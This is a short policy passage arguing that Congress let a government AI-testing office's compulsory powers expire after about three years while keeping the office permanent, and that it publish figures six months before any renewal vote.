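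Congress could also set an expiry date, perhaps after three years, for any testing power it writes into law. AI changes so fast that a limit chosen today will probably make little sense by then. But skilled people may hesitate to join an office that could close, and companies may delay cooperating in the hope that the law will lapse. To limit both problems, Congress could make the office permanent and let only its compulsory powers expire. The published figures should be due at least six months before the renewal vote, so that legislators do not have to decide without a published version of the latest court ruling, as they did in June 2026.
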